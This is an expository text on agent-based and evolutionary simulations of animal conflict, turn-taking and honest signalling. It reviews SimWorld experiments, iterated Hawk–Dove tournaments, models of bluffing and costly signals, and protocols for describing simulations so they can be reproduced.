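A designer can build turn-taking into agents, but among agents that compete and reproduce, it has to survive against rules that yield less. *The evolution of cooperative turn-taking in animal conflict* (Franz, van der Post and colleagues, 2011) tested this with simulated animals that recognise one another. Each animal has a separate level of willingness to fight each member of its group, so losing to one doesn't affect how it treats another. This avoids the problems that Scheutz's rule has in groups, but requires each animal to keep a memory for every other member.

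An inherited "update factor" between −1 and 1 determines how the result of a fight changes an animal's willingness to fight the same opponent again. At −1, winning reduces that willingness to 0 and losing raises it to 1, so the two take turns winning. At 1, the effects are reversed, and the first winner dominates from then on. The animals differ in strength, and each round of fighting harms the weaker one more and gives both a noisy estimate of the difference. A second inherited number sets how sure an animal must be that it is weaker before it gives up.

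Franz and colleagues simulated 1,000 groups of ten animals. Every pair in a group had ten conflicts per generation, and animals that did well had more offspring. The 200 runs lasted 5,000 generations each and used resource values from 1 to 10. On the same scale, each animal lost 1 in a round of fighting between equals.

Turn-taking evolved only at values of 4 or less. Even at those values, some populations instead evolved what Franz and colleagues call the contest strategy. Animals with this strategy fight long enough to find out who is stronger, and the loser yields in later conflicts. Turn-takers give up their first fight quickly, because they need a winner only to start the alternation.

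To see why both outcomes were stable, Franz and colleagues mixed the two strategies in different proportions. When a contest animal meets a turn-taker, the contest animal does better because it persists longer in fights. The turn-taker keeps trying to claim its turn, which leads to more fights that harm both. But turn-takers do better with each other than contest animals do with each other, so whichever strategy is common tends to stay common. As the resource becomes more valuable, contest animals evolve to fight longer and win more often against turn-takers. When its value is 4, turn-takers do better only if they make up nearly the whole group.

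Turn-taking evolved over a wider range of values when animals judged strength less accurately, had fewer conflicts with each opponent or lived in larger groups. The contest strategy depends on identifying the stronger animal without losing too much in the process, and all three changes make this harder. Franz and colleagues knew of no evidence that wild animals take turns over resources that one of them could monopolise, but they also knew of no one who had looked for it.

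### Fighting, sharing or dominance

Hall, Porter and Dawkins (2019), in *Dominance, Sharing, and Assessment in an Iterated Hawk–Dove Game*, ask when two animals that meet repeatedly will fight, share or settle into dominance. The resource is worth 1. Two Doves get half each, the same average payoff as strict alternation. A fight reduces the winner's payoff by 0.1 in the main simulations and the loser's by 0.2, 0.6 or 1.2. One animal may be more likely to win, and both may know the odds.

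Hall and colleagues entered 16 strategies in a tournament, seven of which used the odds. Each pairing played 10,000 contests of 1,000 rounds. Only one strategy resisted invasion by all the others at all three costs. An animal using it always fights or always yields where the odds make that the better choice. Otherwise it plays tit for tat, sharing at first and then copying its opponent's last move. When both animals use this strategy, the result depends on the loser's cost and on how likely the stronger animal is to win:

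| Cost to the loser | They share if the stronger animal's chance of winning is | They fight in every round after the first if it is | The weaker animal always yields if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.2** | below 64% | 64–82% | above 82% |
| **0.6** | below 60% | never | above 60% |
| **1.2** | never | never | above 50% |

Suppose the stronger animal wins 70 per cent of fights. If losing costs 0.2, the stronger animal averages 0.57 from a fight, more than the 0.5 it would get by sharing. The weaker animal averages 0.13, more than the nothing it would get by yielding, so both keep fighting. If losing costs 0.6, the weaker animal would average −0.15 from a fight, so it yields.

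These results seem to contradict those of Franz and colleagues. In the tournament, an equal division requires that animals lose little by fighting compared with the value of the resource, whereas in the evolutionary simulation, turn-taking requires a resource of low value, so that fighting loses them relatively more. The results probably differ because the stronger animal accepts an equal division for different reasons. In the model of Hall and colleagues, the weaker animal gets its half only because it can credibly threaten to fight, which it can't do when it would expect to lose more by fighting than it could win. A turn-taker in the simulation by Franz and colleagues claims its turn because it lost last time, whether or not the fight is worth it. A designer who controls all the agents doesn't need such a threat, and can have them take turns over valuable resources too.

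Hall and colleagues also ran tournaments for animals that have to learn their odds of winning by fighting. The most successful learners fought for a limited period and then settled into a stable relationship. Learning the odds took longest when the two opponents were closely matched. Some learners began as if they had already won 4, 8 or 12 fights, which kept strong animals from giving up after an unlucky defeat but led to extra losses for weak ones.

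However, a strategy without learning, called "Grim", was also very hard to displace. An animal playing Grim shares until its opponent fights once, then fights in every later round. In a population that plays Grim, a newcomer that starts a fight to test its strength usually gets less than it would have by sharing, even if it turns out to be stronger.

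## Testing a signalling rule in a simulated population

The payoff formula gives what an agent gains from a response rule in one conflict. Whether the agent survives also depends on how often it meets others, which ones it meets and how much energy it has left at each meeting. Scheutz and Schermerhorn therefore tested their rules in SimWorld, a program that simulates agents foraging on a plane. They put agents with different rules into the same world and counted how many of each kind were alive at the end.

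### The simulated world

In the version Scheutz used in 2006, food items worth 800 units of energy each are scattered over a square of 1,800 by 1,800 units. One new item appears in every cycle, the program's unit of time. Each agent starts with 2,000 units of energy. Moving at the standard speed of 4 uses 16 units per cycle (the square of the speed), and staying alive uses 1 more. One food item therefore keeps an agent moving for 47 cycles, and the starting energy lasts about 118 cycles. An agent that runs out of energy dies, and one with enough to spare produces a copy of itself.

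Agents sense food and other agents up to 300 units away. Each thing an agent senses pulls or pushes it with a strength equal to a weight divided by the distance, and the agent moves in the direction of the sum of these forces. In the 2004 article by Scheutz and Schermerhorn, the weight is 20 for food, −20 for what appear to be agents of the same kind, and −5 for agents of other kinds.

Suppose an agent has food 100 units ahead and another agent 50 units ahead, directly in the way. The food attracts it with a strength of 0.2. If the other agent is of the same kind, it repels the first with a strength of 0.4, so the first agent turns away. If it is of a different kind, it repels with a strength of only 0.1, and the first agent carries on towards the food and a probable conflict. Before either agent displays anything, the movement formula has already influenced whom an agent fights.

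Two agents display their propensities and start a conflict when they come within 35 units of each other. The 2004 article gives the order of steps in a cycle:

1. New food appears.
2. Every agent senses its surroundings.
3. Every agent chooses an action.
4. All agents carry out their actions.
5. The program removes dead agents, updates the others and records statistics.

In SimWorld, all agents choose before any of them acts, so an agent cannot wait to see whether its opponent leaves. If agents chose and acted one after another, the second could find the first gone and take the food. Two agents that ignore displays and have propensities of 0.5 both leave in a quarter of SimWorld's rounds, but they would never both leave if they chose and acted in turn and the second always stayed when it found itself alone. *VISA* (He, 2026) cites a replication study which found that model descriptions frequently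 lacked information about scheduling and the order in which agents act.

### Choosing what to compare

A tester can fill the simulated world with one kind of agent or mix several. A population of one kind suits a company that controls every robot in its warehouse, because it shows how well the robots do when all of them follow the rule. Where outsiders can add their own agents, a mixed population shows whether agents that follow the rule can compete with agents that don't. A rule can pass one test and fail the other. In the 2003 study by Scheutz and Schermerhorn, agents that always left did as well as any other kind when they shared the world only with their own kind, but died out when they shared it with agents that sometimes fought.

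Mixing two kinds of agent at a time keeps the results easy to interpret, though a rule that wins every pairing could still do badly among three or more kinds. Testing every pair also takes many runs, since eight kinds make 28 pairs and 40 runs per pair comes to 1,120 simulations.

Simulations must be repeated because food and agents start in random places, and a lucky start can decide a run. Scheutz and Schermerhorn used 40 runs per experiment. For some of the 2006 experiments, Scheutz also ran each set of starting positions again with the two kinds of agent swapped, so that neither kind could benefit from better positions.

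The usual measure is the number of agents of each kind alive after 10,000 cycles. It reflects everything that affects survival, including fights, missed meals and wasted journeys, so the tester doesn't have to decide how much each should count. But it doesn't show which of these factors caused more agents of one kind to survive.

Strategies can be fixed or can evolve. SimWorld can mutate offspring, but Scheutz and Schermerhorn turned this off in 2003, so every agent had its parent's rule. One kind of agent could displace another, but no new rule could appear. Chesney, Jaffer and Pasley (2024), in *Examining inverse generative social science to study targets of interest*, assess an approach in which the rules evolve. A program starts with random rules, simulates each one, and breeds new rules from those whose results come closest to observed data. This can find rules that nobody would have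 thought of. But they point out that infinitely many rules can produce the same overall result, so a close match doesn't reveal which rule real agents follow.

### Signal-readers against non-readers

The 2003 study compared agents that follow the social rule with agents that ignore displays. In this version of SimWorld, a collision kills both agents, so each has a reflex to turn and run from any other agent nearby. To fight, an agent suppresses the reflex and stays where it is. Each mixed run began with 20 agents of each kind and lasted 10,000 cycles, or about 29 generations.

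Scheutz and Schermerhorn expected more survivors in pure populations of signal-readers than in pure populations of non-readers, because readers should waste less energy on fights and abandon less food. They found no such difference. Agents that always left survived in similar numbers. Only agents that always fought did much worse, with about a third as many survivors. Scheutz and Schermerhorn suggest that the readers' advantage might show in a more crowded world or one with less food.

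In mixed populations the readers did better. Scheutz and Schermerhorn write that nearly twice as many readers as non-readers survived, but the results they list for the 40 runs give averages of 31.2 and 19.2, a ratio of 1.6:

| Runs | Average surviving readers | Average surviving non-readers | Runs in which more readers survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1–20** | 38.8 | 11.4 | 17 of 20 |
| **21–40** | 23.6 | 27.1 | 7 of 20 |
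| **All 40** | 31.2 | 19.2 | 24 of 40 |

The results varied widely between runs. The first ended with 5 readers and 44 non-readers, and the third with 50 readers and no non-readers. Fewer than ten non-readers survived in 16 runs, and fewer than ten readers survived in five. But the total number of agents was between 43 and 59 in every run, probably because the food supply could support only about 50, so more readers meant fewer non-readers.

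Chance alone can produce swings this large. Suppose a population of 50 is split evenly between two *identical* kinds, and in each generation every newborn copies a parent picked at random. After 30 generations, the difference between the sizes of the two groups has a standard deviation of about 34 agents. The differences in the 2003 runs also have a standard deviation of 34. A single run therefore provides almost no evidence about the rule, and only the average over many runs is informative.

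On average, 12 more readers than non-readers survived, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1 to 23. The advantage is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Oddly, all of it comes from the first 20 runs. If Scheutz and Schermerhorn set up all 40 runs in the same way, a gap this wide between the two halves should occur by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. Nobody planned this comparison in advance, so the gap may still be a coincidence, but anyone repeating the experiment should check for it.

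The pure and mixed results can be reconciled. An advantage of 1.7 per cent per generation, compounded over 29 generations, turns an even split into a split of 31 to 19. In a pure population, the same advantage might mean one extra survivor in 50, which 40 runs could easily miss. So the 2003 study gives some reason to expect readers to displace non-readers, but almost none to expect a fleet made up entirely of readers to do noticeably better.

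### Eight kinds of agent

Scheutz later compared eight kinds of agent in pairs. One always fights and another always leaves. The other six ignore displays, follow the social rule or follow the rational rule, each with or without turn-taking. Each run started with 50 food items and 25 agents of each of the two kinds being compared.

No always-fight agents survived against any rival, and always-leave agents outlived only the always-fight agents. Agents that read signals generally outlived agents that didn't. Non-readers that took turns were an exception and did worse only against the two kinds that both took turns and read signals. In this world, then, adjusting to past wins and losses helped more than reading the opponent's display. The best kind followed the rational rule and took turns, and none of its rivals survived.

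Turn-taking may have helped so much because it directs food to the agents that need it. An agent that has just lost a conflict has used energy to leave and eaten nothing, and the rule makes it more likely to win its next conflict. The winner has just gained 800 units, so losing its next conflict would harm it less. Without turn-taking, a signal-reader can lose several conflicts in a row and starve while others have energy to spare.

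These results are less open to doubt than those of 2003, at least for the best and worst kinds, because luck cannot plausibly explain one kind dying out in all 40 runs.

### How foraging reversed the ranking

In the eight-kind comparison, agents moved towards food and ignored one another until they met. In 2006, Scheutz gave always-fight agents a negative weight for their own kind, so that they steered away from each other. He left their rivals unchanged. With a weight of −10, some always-fight agents survived against every rival he tried. With −20, they outlived all five kinds of rival, including the two that had done best before, though a few rational turn-takers remained in some runs.

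The payoffs explain most of this. An always-fight agent that meets a non-reader with a propensity of 0.5 wins after two rounds on average and gains 800 − 100 = 700. If its opponent follows the rational rule, the opponent leaves at once and the gain rises to 750. But two always-fight agents with 2,000 units each fight until both are dead. An always-fight agent loses 650 per conflict on average when half of its conflicts are with other always-fight agents, and breaks even when about a quarter are.

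So reading signals had never protected the other agents. The rational rule even makes them easier victims, because they give up the food without harming the attacker. The always-fight agents had died out because they fought one another, and avoidance removed that weakness. Once their rivals are gone, the always-fight agents keep apart and hardly ever fight, as long as they have enough room.

Avoidance also spreads agents out, which could help any forager find food. But this spreading is probably not the main reason for the reversal, because always-leave agents gained much less from the same weights. At a weight of −20, they outlived only the non-readers that took turns. Ordinary non-readers benefited more when Scheutz made them avoid their own kind and seek out others. At most settings, these non-readers outlived every kind of rival except the rational turn-takers.

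However, none of the rivals in these experiments could avoid their own kind. Scheutz was therefore comparing fighters that choose their opponents with signal-readers that don't. Giving both sides the same foraging weights would test whether always fighting is still the better strategy when the rivals can also choose.

An agent must recognise its own kind from a distance to avoid it. An always-fight agent that can do this in effect knows in advance which opponents will never yield. The winners therefore also used information about what others were likely to do, but they used it before the conflict began and got it from a label that no agent in SimWorld can fake.

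A designer who had seen only the earlier comparison would have dismissed always fighting as the worst choice. The decisive factor in the 2006 experiments was whom the agents met, so the rule that decides who yields needs testing together with whatever decides who meets whom, such as a robot's route planner. *Predicting Population Dynamics and Evolutionary Trajectories based on Performance Evaluations* (Scheutz and Schermerhorn, 2005) proposes predicting how a kind of agent will fare in a complex task from its performance in a simpler one, adjusting for costs and other factors that the simpler task leaves out.

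The reversal also makes it harder to combine the studies. The movement formula in the 2004 article already has a weight of −20 for what seems to be the agent's own kind, whereas the eight-kind comparison had no such avoidance. Differences between their results could therefore come from the movement formula rather than signals.

### Describing the model so that others can check it

Readers can't check a simulation unless they know exactly what the program does. The standard format for describing agent-based models is ODD, short for Overview, Design concepts and Details. In *The ODD Protocol for Describing Agent-Based and Other Simulation Models*, Grimm, Railsback and colleagues (2020) set out its seven elements, which are the model's purpose, its entities and their variables, the schedule, the design concepts, the starting conditions, the input data and a full account of each process. Their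 motto is "Describe what the program does, not what you think the model does", because modellers tend to describe the model they have in mind.

Without such a format, details can go missing. Scheutz's 2006 paper, for example, gives no value for the energy an agent needs to reproduce, and it uses the same symbol for this quantity as for the distance at which conflicts start. The missing value matters because the other figures can't be reconciled without it. New food supplies 800 units per cycle, enough for 47 agents moving at the standard speed, yet the scales on the survivor graphs go to 90 or more. Perhaps newborn agents start with more energy than their parents give up, but anyone rebuilding the model would have to guess.

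A standard format for describing models makes it practical to rebuild them. *Using the ODD protocol and NetLogo to replicate agent-based models* (Grimm, Berger and Calabrese, 2025) reports an experiment in which researchers rewrote the descriptions of 18 published models, most of them fairly simple, in the ODD format. They then programmed the models in NetLogo, a language designed for agent-based simulation. The researchers had little or no experience with ODD or NetLogo, but they reproduced at least one main result for 15 of the models and took five days per model on average.

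Newer methods leave part of the checking to a computer. In VISA, He replaces prose with eight linked tables, which a program checks against 19 rules for consistency. He rebuilt two published models in a different programming language from their tables alone. A third model passed all 19 checks, but he could not reproduce it because it relied on a proprietary movement library and unavailable data. Xanthopoulou, Prinz and colleagues (2026), in *Transparent and Accessible ABMs with FODD*, go further and generate the program from a formal version of ODD, which makes the description and the code less likely to diverge. Such methods would probably detect a missing reproduction threshold, but they might miss the reversed actions in the 2004 pseudo-code, which are complete and consistent but wrong.

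If a language model makes the agents' decisions, the description must also cover its instructions and how the program turns its answers into actions. In *ODD+LLM*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) rebuilt a published game in which 24 agents repeatedly pick one of two letters and score points for matching a partner. The original instructions had the model answer as an outside observer, and 7 of 20 runs settled on the letter M. When Downes and colleagues had it answer as a player, all 20 runs settled on M, in a third of the time. They also reviewed 28 published simulations with language-model agents and found that none fully specified its main request to the model.

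### Ways a test can mislead

A common fault in these tests, even fully described ones, is the lack of a control without signals. Signal-readers have information about their opponents that non-readers lack, and the social rule also pushes their propensities away from the middle. To separate these two effects, a tester can keep the rule but show each agent a randomly chosen agent's display instead of its opponent's. Under the rational rule, exactly one of the two agents would then leave in only about half of first rounds, whereas with genuine displays this happens in all of them. If just as many agents survive with the scrambled displays, the signals did not cause the result. Noble's simulation of threats included control conditions. Running two identical groups against each other under different names is also useful because it shows how large a difference chance can produce.

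The ranking of the rules can also depend on invented payoffs. In the 2006 simulation, leaving used seven times as much energy as a round of fighting. If Scheutz had swapped the two figures, an always-fight agent would gain only 100 from a non-reader with a propensity of 0.5. The always-fight agent would break even only if fewer than one in twenty of its conflicts were with its own kind. The foraging reversal might then disappear.

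In *SWAGES*, Scheutz, Schermerhorn and colleagues present a system that spreads SimWorld runs over many computers, which makes it practical to vary such numbers. Their example combines ten starting numbers of agents, 20 starting numbers of food items and nine rates of new food, with 40 runs for each combination. That makes 72,000 runs, though they count 80,000, which would be the total for ten rates.

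Survivor counts alone can hide important differences in behaviour. In the 2003 simulations of pure populations, about as many always-leave agents survived as signal-readers, even though two always-leave agents that meet both abandon the food. When kinds that behave so differently have similar survivor counts, the tester should also count fights, abandoned food and causes of death, which Scheutz and colleagues can record in SWAGES. In mixed populations, survivor counts are also misleading because a kind can increase its share by starving its rivals, which doesn't help a designer who wants all the agents to do well.

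A wide confidence interval, or a result that appears in only half of the runs, is a sign of too few runs. The interval for the 2003 comparison extends 11 agents either side of the average, and narrowing it to 5 would take about 170 runs. Testing many rules also raises the risk of a false positive. As Chesney and colleagues explain, a researcher who tests 20 worthless ideas at the 5 per cent level should expect one of them to look real. Similarly, a researcher who compares 28 pairs of agent kinds that don't really differ should expect one or two pairs to look different.

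Finally, a population without liars makes any response rule look safer than it is. The agents in the 2003 study and in the eight-kind comparison displayed their real propensities. Scheutz and Schermerhorn added liars in 2004. This is easy to do because their pseudo-code stores an agent's propensity and its display separately, so a tester can set the display higher than the propensity. Under the rational rule, an agent with a propensity of 0.4 that displays 1 would drive away every honest opponent it met.

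## Keeping signals truthful when bluffing pays

With the 2004 payoffs, an agent with a propensity of 0.4 that drives off an honest opponent by displaying 1 gets 270, instead of the −90 it would get by yielding. The false display itself doesn't reduce the agent's payoff, so bluffing leaves it 360 better off.

### Why free threats should stop working

Maynard Smith argued that free threats cannot stay credible. Suppose that at first agents threaten only when they are going to fight, and everyone yields to a threat. An agent that isn't going to fight then does better by threatening too, because its opponent will yield. Bluffers therefore have more offspring, and as they spread, threats become less reliable. Eventually, agents that challenge threats do better than agents that yield to them. Once the challengers have taken over, even true threats have no effect.

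With the 2004 payoffs, an opponent does better to hold out for two rounds than to yield as soon as more than 24 per cent of threats are bluffs. This assumes that every agent that threatens displays 1, and that real fighters fight for as long as it takes while bluffers give up after one round. An opponent that yields gets −90. One that holds out for two rounds gets 220 from a bluffer but −190 from a real fighter, because it loses energy in both rounds and then has to leave anyway.

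Bluffing is worthwhile as long as more than 12 per cent of opponents yield, because a bluff brings 270 if the opponent yields and −140 if it holds out, compared with −90 for leaving at once. If agents have only these options, neither side can gain by changing its behaviour when about a quarter of threats are bluffs and seven in eight opponents hold out. Most threats would still be genuine, but they would prevent few fights.

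The biologists John Krebs and Richard Dawkins expected an arms race instead, in which opponents become more sceptical and displays become more extravagant and burdensome to produce. Noble (1999), in *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication*, tested this with a game in which one animal can tell another about something only the first knows, such as the presence of food. In the simple version, signalling evolved only if both sides gained from it, and the signallers then used the two available signals that lost them the least, so no arms race began. His thesis chapter *Co-operative and competitive signalling* derives the condition for honesty. The sender must gain more from a correct response than it loses by signalling, and the receiver must gain more than it loses by responding. This game favours honesty more than a contest does, because the sender doesn't care how the receiver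 reacts when there is nothing to report, whereas in a contest the sender always wants the opponent to leave.

### Enquist's reply

In 1985, the ethologist Magnus Enquist published a model in which free signals can stay honest. As Noble describes it, each contestant is either strong or weak and sends one of two free signals before deciding whether to fight or flee. Weak animals defer to a signal of strength, and only evenly matched animals fight. This is stable if

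0.5*v* − *c* > *v* − *d*

where *v* is the value of the resource, *c* is the cost of an escalated fight between equals, and *d* is the cost to a weak animal of being attacked by a strong one.

If half the population is weak, the condition follows from a weak animal's choice between honesty and bluffing. An honest weak animal fights other weak animals, for an average payoff of 0.5*v* − *c*, and retreats from strong ones, for 0. If it claims to be strong, weak opponents retreat and it gets *v*, but strong opponents attack and it gets −*d*. It meets both kinds equally often, so honesty is better if 0.5*v* − *c* is more than *v* − *d*.

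With *v* = 100 and *c* = 20, the left-hand side is 30, so weak animals do better by being honest only if *d*, the loss from a strong opponent's attack, is more than 70. If *d* is 100, the right-hand side is 0 and honesty is better. If *d* is 60, the right-hand side is 40 and bluffing is better.

The required *d* also depends on the share of weak animals in the population. If 80 per cent are weak, a bluffer seldom meets an animal that can punish it, and *d* has to exceed 280. If only 20 per cent are weak, 17.5 is enough.

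In this model, the cost *d* falls only on animals that claim to be strong and get attacked, so lying is risky even though the signals themselves have no cost. *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour, 2026) cites later theoretical work in which honesty also depends on the cost of cheating, not on how much honest signallers waste.

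SimWorld has nothing equivalent to *d*. Both agents lose 50 in a round of fighting, whatever their propensities, because a low propensity makes an agent tend to give up but doesn't make it weaker. An agent caught bluffing can leave after one round with little harm. In a second model by Enquist, free signals of aggressive intent stay honest. A displayed propensity is such a signal, but SimWorld's payoffs include no penalty for overstating it.

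Peter Hurd extended Enquist's first model in 1997 and found, surprisingly, that weak animals may honestly use the signal that lowers their payoff more. Suppose that signalling weakness lowers the payoff by 10 in the example above, signalling strength doesn't lower it, and *d* is 100. Over one meeting with each kind of opponent, an honest weak animal gets 30 − 20 = 10, while a bluffer gets 100 − 100 = 0. The weak animal accepts a loss of 10 in each meeting to avoid being mistaken for a strong one, so the danger of a false claim, rather than the loss from signalling, keeps it honest.

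In 1987, P. G. Caryl criticised Enquist's method and argued that the first model, properly reconsidered, leads to the opposite conclusion. Noble interprets Caryl as objecting that the model misses the details of animal conflict. Timing is one detail that could easily matter, because if a bluffer can see an attack coming and escape unhurt, *d* is small and the condition fails.

### Costly displays and bluffing by the weakest

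Amotz Zahavi's handicap principle, proposed in 1975, relies on wasteful signals, since an animal that can waste energy on a display must have energy to spare. De Bourcier and Wheeler (1995), in *Aggressive Signaling Meets Adaptive Receiving*, stress that the same signal must take proportionally more from a weak animal than from a strong one. Suppose a convincing display brings any animal a benefit of 50. If strong animals lose 20 by displaying and weak animals lose 80, only the strong gain overall. If every animal loses 40, they all gain overall, so the display doesn't show which are strong, even though it is wasteful.

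In Eldridge Adams and Michael Mesterton-Gibbons's 1995 model, threatening leaves a weak animal vulnerable to serious injury if it fails to deter a probably stronger opponent. But weak animals also gain proportionally more from a successful threat, presumably because they have so little chance of winning the resource in a fight. Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons predicted that the very strong and the very weak would make threats, and that opponents would sometimes heed them. On this view, a signalling system can survive even if it always contains some bluffers, such as newly moulted mantis shrimp.

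### Noble's simulation

Noble's 1998 simulation tested these competing predictions. Two simulated animals contest a resource worth 100, and each moves along the scale from fleeing to attacking described earlier. An animal past the attack line injures its opponent at every time step by an amount equal to its own fighting ability, which is between 5 and 15. The program draws this ability afresh for each contest, so offspring cannot inherit it. An animal loses about 1 unit per step while holding a position just short of attack, and nothing for backing away. The contest ends when one animal flees or has lost more than 200 units. If neither happens within 50 steps, the contest ends and neither animal gets the resource.

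Each animal knows its own ability and sees both positions on the scale, but not its opponent's ability. Its controller is a neural network of five interconnected neurons that can retain some memory of earlier steps, and a random input lets it vary its behaviour. Any threats, and any responses to them, had to evolve, because Noble programmed none. He ran populations of 100 for 5,000 generations. Each generation played 500 contests, and animals with above-average energy per contest had offspring.

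Noble used two controls. In the "blind" condition, the animals couldn't see the opponent's position, so they couldn't communicate. In the "unfakeable" condition, they saw the opponent's true ability. He tested the main condition and both controls with abilities spread evenly between 5 and 15, and again with every animal either weak (5) or strong (15). He ran each of the six combinations ten times and analysed the last 1,000 generations.

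Animals in the main condition behaved like those in the blind condition. If useful signals had evolved, they should have behaved like the animals that saw the opponent's true ability. When abilities were evenly spread, all-out fights settled 24.5 per cent of contests, not significantly different from the share in the blind condition. The average gain would have been 50 per contest if free signals had always made the weaker animal retreat at once. Animals that saw true ability gained nearly 60 per cent of that on average, while those in the main condition made an average loss.

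There is little evidence that the animals in the main condition were saving their all-out fights for close matches. Of those fights, 41 per cent were between animals whose abilities differed by less than 2, but 36 per cent of random pairs would be that close, and fights between blind animals were just as likely to be close matches.

The animals' movements did contain information about their strength. Strong animals nearly always opened by advancing. The weakest did so about a third of the time, and Noble describes these advances as attempted bluffs. If half the opponents were strong and always advanced, and the rest advanced a third of the time, three out of four advancing opponents would be strong. Yet the opponent's ability explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in an animal's own position after four steps. Weaker animals won some contests after bluffing, but they won almost as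 often against blind opponents, so the bluffs probably didn't fool anyone.

Contests lasted only about ten steps on average, and most animals headed straight for one end of the scale. Even the blind animals avoided all-out fights most of the time, because each could base its decisions on its own strength. Noble concludes that coordination does not always require communication, though the results for animals that saw true ability show how much better reliable information would have been.

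The result supports Maynard Smith, as Noble says, but Noble also counts it against Enquist and Hurd. It is a weaker test of Enquist's model than it seems, because the payoffs probably don't meet Enquist's condition. Two equal animals that fight to the finish lose about 200 each, and a weak animal beaten by a strong one also loses about 200. The condition would then require 50 − 200 to be more than 100 − 200, which is false. Animals could cut a fight short by fleeing, so neither cost was fixed. Still, bluffing was not clearly more dangerous than honest fighting, and without that difference Enquist's model does not predict honesty.

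### Why another simulation found more reliable signals

Wheeler and de Bourcier had reported a simulation in which honest signals of aggression evolved once signalling carried a large enough penalty. Their follow-up shows how this worked. Thirty simulated foragers start on a plane scattered with food, and each displays its level of aggression to every other forager in sight. The more threatening a display, the more likely others are to move away. Each forager inherits a tendency to exaggerate by 0 to 100 per cent. Foragers fight if they touch, losing 100 units of energy per step.

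De Bourcier and Wheeler varied how much energy foragers used to display aggression. When each unit of displayed aggression used 0.002 units of energy per step, an honest forager at the starting aggression level of 100 used 0.2 units per step, and one that doubled its display used 0.4. Foragers that exaggerated by more than 75 per cent were the most successful group in every run. When the rate was 0.2, the same displays used 20 and 40 units per step, while a particle of food provided only 45. Foragers that exaggerated by less than 50 per cent then dominated, but moderate bluffing persisted. When de Bourcier and Wheeler raised the rate much further to force more honesty, the whole population soon died out.

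This result differs from Noble's partly because these foragers could not learn to ignore a display. Their movement formula treated every threat as accurate, so opponents could not stop listening, as they do in Maynard Smith's argument. De Bourcier and Wheeler therefore ran a second experiment in which the weight foragers gave to displays could also evolve, anywhere between zero and double the displayed value. Foragers could now display anything from zero to twice their real aggression.

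When the penalty for displaying was small, the most successful foragers usually showed at least one and a half times their real aggression. The most successful receivers still gave displays at least one and a half times their face value. De Bourcier and Wheeler suggest this was because foragers had no other information about their opponents and got into more fights if they ignored displays. When the penalty was large, the most common signallers showed less than half their real aggression, and receivers again gave displays extra weight. A forager that shows half its aggression to a receiver that doubles every display has the same effect as an honest forager taken at face value, but incurs half the penalty.

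Exaggeration is therefore harmless if everyone exaggerates by the same factor and receivers correct for it. Agents that follow the rational rule don't need to correct, because doubling every display leaves the order unchanged. Exaggeration causes problems when some agents exaggerate more than others, or when displays reach the top of the scale. If agents with propensities of 0.6 and 0.7 both double them, both display the maximum of 1, and the rule no longer gives a clear winner.

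The two simulations also differed in the penalty for making a threat. In Noble's, the penalty for hovering just short of attack for a whole ten-step contest would have been about 10, a tenth of the value of the resource, so he never tested whether a severe penalty would restrain bluffing. De Bourcier and Wheeler measured how exaggerated displays were, while Noble measured whether displays prevented fights. Because De Bourcier and Wheeler had no blind control, their foragers' more reliable displays are not evidence that the population was better off for having them.

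### Liars in SimWorld

In 2004, Scheutz and Schermerhorn added liars to SimWorld. These agents ignore other agents' displays and show false ones themselves. In one experiment, the liars competed with honest agents that apply the social rule a set number of times. Another experiment also included honest agents that follow the rational rule. Scheutz and Schermerhorn found that leaving part of the decision to chance was sometimes an advantage against liars.

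The payoff formula shows why. Suppose a liar with a true propensity of 0.5 displays 1 and meets an honest agent whose propensity is also 0.5:

| Times the honest agent applies the social rule | Its chance of continuing | Both leave in the first round | Honest agent's payoff | Liar's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0 (ignores the display)** | 50% | 25% | 13 | 13 |
| **1** | 25% | 38% | −46 | 57 |
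| **2** | 6% | 47% | −80 | 83 |
| **Rational rule** | 0% | 50% | −90 | 90 |

The liar leaves half the time despite its display, but an agent that follows the rational rule always leaves, so in half of these meetings both walk away from the food. An agent that applies the social rule once stays in a quarter of first rounds, and sometimes gets the food because the liar gives up. Applying the rule a second time removes most of this protection.

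The difference between the two rules is even clearer when the lie is small, because the social rule limits a lie's effect according to its size. If the liar displays 0.6 instead of 1, applying the social rule once lowers the honest agent's propensity only from 0.5 to 0.42, and the honest agent's payoff is −8. Under the rational rule, its payoff is still −90, since even the slightest exaggeration can decide the whole conflict.

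This protection lowers agents' payoffs when opponents are honest. In the earlier example with propensities of 0.6 and 0.4, agents average 90 per meeting under the rational rule but only 34 if they apply the social rule once. If they also meet liars like the one in the table, applying the social rule once becomes better than the rational rule only when about half of all opponents are liars. By then, an agent would do better still by ignoring displays, so keeping an element of chance is a better defence than strict obedience but not the best one in these single conflicts.

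Liars can easily become that common. A liar gets about 90 from an opponent that follows the rational rule, as much as such opponents average against each other. When two liars meet, each averages 13, whereas an honest agent that yields to a liar gets −90. Liars therefore spread through a population that follows the rational rule, and their average falls towards 13 as they run out of honest opponents. Chance may have had an advantage only in some situations because that advantage depends on how many liars there are.

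### What a designer can do about lying

A designer who controls all the agents can program them to display their real propensities. The designer needs other ways to keep signals truthful when outsiders can add agents, or when agents learn from experience and may discover that lying benefits them.

Penalizing displays works badly if the penalty is the same for every agent. Since a lie can gain 360, the penalty must be at least that large to deter it. But an honest winner that incurs a penalty of 360 for the same display ends up with 270 − 360 = −90, which is what it would have got by leaving. The penalty has to be larger for liars, as the handicap principle requires. This is easier to arrange for displays of strength than for displays of willingness, because a display of strength can use up the energy or power it is meant to show.

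The model by Abolhasani and colleagues provides another reason not to rely on costly signals. Each agent can send any of 100 signals, which reduce its payoff by between 0 and 0.5, and inherits a list of the signals that it answers by cooperating. One of the games is Snowdrift, where cooperating corresponds to playing Dove. Two cooperators get 3 each, a lone cooperator gets 1 and its opponent 5, and two defectors get nothing. In simulations with 1,800 agents, costly signals spread, but mainly because other agents cooperated with their senders at the time. Once a signal became common, more agents learned to exploit those who used it, and the population moved on to other signals.

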